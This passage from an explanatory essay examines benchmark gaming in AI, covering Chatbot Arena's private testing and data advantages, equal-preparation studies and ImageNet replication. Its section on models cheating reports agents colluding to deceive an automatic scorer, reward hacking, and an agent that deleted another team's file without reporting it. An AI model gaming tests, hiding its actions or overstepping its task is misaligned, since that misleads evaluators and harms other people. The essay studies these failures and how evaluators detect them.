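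Each of these limits works better if the developer has an independent measure of quality. With the stronger judge's marks, Yang and colleagues could see the peak soon after it happened and return to an earlier version. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. That seems too strict for a chatbot's summaries, because a developer can undo a bad training run. Their argument is stronger where the harm would be irreversible or the system could resist correction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. They give conditions under which such systems bring about catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large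 amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem doesn't specify that amount for a real system.

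## Do benchmarks tell us less about AI models as more rides on them?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Customers, investors and journalists use the scores to compare AI models from different developers. Benchmarking is much closer to Frankel and Kartik's setting than training is, because many developers compete on one public score, all of them value a high rank, and some have far better means of raising their scores than others.

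The natural score is what a model would get if its developer had ignored the benchmark while building it. A developer's gaming ability depends on its money, staff, access to data that resembles the test, and willingness to use them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than anyone has of how to create meaningful new benchmarks. The stakes are the sales, funding and attention that a higher ranking brings. For a customer, quality might be how well the model would do her own work.

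Unlike a fixed reward function, people who use benchmarks can become suspicious of them. A customer who stops trusting a leaderboard can give it less weight or switch to another one. Customers have many alternatives, since researchers now create and solve new benchmarks at a steady pace, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### Private tests and extra data on Chatbot Arena

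On the website Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site's operators assume that each model has a strength π, and that model i beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). They estimate the strengths from the votes and convert them into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points would be expected to win about 52% of the votes between them.

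Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They began the audit after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

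Publishing the best of several scores helps a developer even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin and the errors are normally distributed, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average, and the best of three about 8.

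The versions that developers really test differ from one another, so choosing the best one raises the score more than it would with identical versions, but some of that gain is genuine. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer who publishes the second version is probably offering a model that voters like better. The ranking is less reliable because only some developers get to choose this way. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private versions, for example to three per developer, and permanently publishing every score.

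The Arena also gives developers data. By the audit's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download received a combined 29.7%. Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of a Meta model of similar size. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

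| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. However, MMLU measures only one part of quality, and a model trained on what people actually ask may also serve them better. The experiment shows how much Arena data could help a developer, but doesn't establish that any particular company trained on it.

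The companies with the most private tests and data also have the money to build strong models, so gaming ability and quality are probably positively correlated. In the linear model, this correlation reduces the information a score loses. The Arena may therefore still separate the strongest models from the weakest fairly well, while underrating a good model from a small lab.

Some of the Arena's problems don't come from gaming. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models and hadn't announced it. The share of prompts in languages other than English also rose, from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that left the comparison early keeps a score from the old mix of prompts, even if it would do much better or worse on the new one. When the researchers simulated four models and withdrew one halfway through such a shift, the final ranking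 changed completely.

### Models that cheat during the test

Models can also game a benchmark themselves while taking it. This happens with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

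In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

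OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1% with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking among the models that cheated least means little. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

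Differences this large could easily change a ranking. Suppose a scoring program counts every cheat as a success. A model that can honestly solve 60% of the tasks and cheats on 1% of the rest scores 60.4%. A weaker model that can honestly solve 40% and cheats on 60% of the rest scores 76%.

The tracker's results support the assumption that gaming ability varies. Even one developer's models can differ widely, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. But the results can't show what higher stakes do, because the headline figure is a single rate for each model, with no comparison between low and high stakes. An agent gains nothing from its developer's place on a leaderboard, so higher stakes would have to act through the developer, and they could raise or lower the cheating rate. A developer under pressure might train harder on rewards that resemble the test, and so encourage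 reward hacking. But it might also train the cheating out if customers start to choose models by their cheating rates.

An evaluator, unlike a university whose applicants had tutors, can often find the gaming in the record of the test and mark those runs as failures. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed old agent evaluations and found cases, including on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent used information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag rule violations. Both methods miss some cases, and AISI treats its counts as minimums. NIST also warns that its results for different benchmarks may come from different sets of models, so they don't reliably show which benchmarks attract the most cheating.

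### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation distorts a benchmark, preparing all models equally should remove the distortion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried this on 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They studied practice on the kind of task a test uses, such as multiple-choice questions, rather than memorisation of the test itself. They consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of it than others.

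They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models might do better simply because developers had spent more computing power on them, so the researchers fitted this formula:

score = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is the computation used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

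The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

They could also create the lead artificially. When they gave the extra training to copies of the older models, the copies pulled ahead of the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The difference disappeared after they trained both groups further.

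Changing the format of a test had a similar effect. Questions in ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally don't list the answer options. A model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no clear lead on either test until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they stopped listing the options. Newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily better at the subjects tested.

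After all the models received the same preparation, they moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking. One moved 21 places. If the rankings before and after had been unrelated, the average move would have been about 19 places, so the original scores were still a useful guide to which models were better.

The 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as test technique, so models that score the same after training on them may not have been equally capable beforehand. This is less of a concern for MMLU, where changing the format was enough to remove the lead.

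Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a method that shows the model far fewer answers. They first trained each model on a single question with its correct answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each attempt that matched the model's most common answer to that question.

Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions' published scores averaged 27 points above the original's, but the lead almost vanished after equal preparation. The published scores come from different papers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the original gap. Versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so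 the method doesn't simply make all models look alike. Training on the test questions could inflate the results, but models did almost as well on questions that Wang and Heckel had left out of the training.

Wang and Heckel's method is also less sensitive than the older one to the choice of training examples. With the older method, the same small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection the 1,000 examples came from. With theirs, changing the single example made a difference of less than one point.

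A little preparation can make a benchmark more informative, much as a small payment made PISA more informative about the American students who had left questions blank. Wang and Heckel found that models without special training did badly on a test of medical diagnosis, but were about as accurate as doctors once familiar with the task. Among the older models in the 2024 study, computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after 64,000 examples. Many of these models had at first scored no better than guessing, so their scores didn't show which were more capable.

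Giving every model the same preparation costs little compared with building one, and it doesn't burden the participants the way exam coaching burdens students. But the evaluator must be able to retrain every model, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models in this way. Both studies used models that anyone can download.

### Rankings that survived a fresh test

Image recognition is a well-known counterexample to the idea that competition ruins a benchmark. For years, researchers competed to improve their scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A good result could matter a great deal, as when a neural network's win in 2012 started the deep learning boom.

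*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on an old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one, whereas models that had got ahead by exploiting quirks of the old tests should have lost most of their advantage. The paper attributed the lower accuracy to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning to the old tests.

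Equal preparation may partly explain ImageNet's stability, since gaming does no harm in the theoretical model when everyone games equally. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that older benchmarks came with training data that all participants used, while developers of language models choose their own. But image classifiers and language models differ in too many other ways for this one example to confirm the explanation.

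A fresh test set also can't reveal every kind of gaming, because a model that has practised multiple-choice questions will do well on new ones too.

| Way of raising a score | Does a fresh test of the same kind reveal it? | Does equal preparation even it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the test questions | Yes | Not reliably |
| Practising the same kind of task | No | Largely |
| Publishing the luckiest of several scores | Yes | No |
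| Cheating the scoring program | Only if the new test closes the loophole | No |

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2024 study, has since written a book on benchmarks. He told Quanta Magazine that they are "the mistake that made machine learning", and thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. His work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner suggests that trusting a ranking requires the models to have had the same preparation for the task. They compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

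### Comparing a benchmark before and after it becomes prominent

The evidence shows that developers and models differ in how much they game benchmarks, and that this can distort comparisons. None of these studies measures whether the distortion grows with the stakes. To test this, a researcher could create two versions of a benchmark at the outset, publish one and keep the other private. She would then calculate how well public scores predict private ones, separately for models built before and after the benchmark became prominent. If higher stakes make scores less informative, R² should be lower for the later models, and the developers with the most resources should have the largest gaps between their public and private scores.

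A falling R² alone would not be enough to show gaming, because R² also falls when models become more alike, just as it does when a more selective group takes an exam. If public scores differ from private ones only by a random error of 3 points, and competition narrows the spread of private scores from 10 points to 5, R² drops from 0.92 to 0.74 without any gaming. The researcher would therefore need a second benchmark of similar difficulty that stayed obscure to compare against, much as the Brazilian study compared states that had switched to the ENEM with states that hadn't yet.

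She would also need a measure of quality in a different format, such as success at real work, because practice at multiple choice raises scores on a private copy of a multiple-choice test as much as on the public one. She should also test every model she can obtain, including those whose developers chose not to publish a score. Otherwise, a developer could make the benchmark look more or less informative by choosing which results to release.
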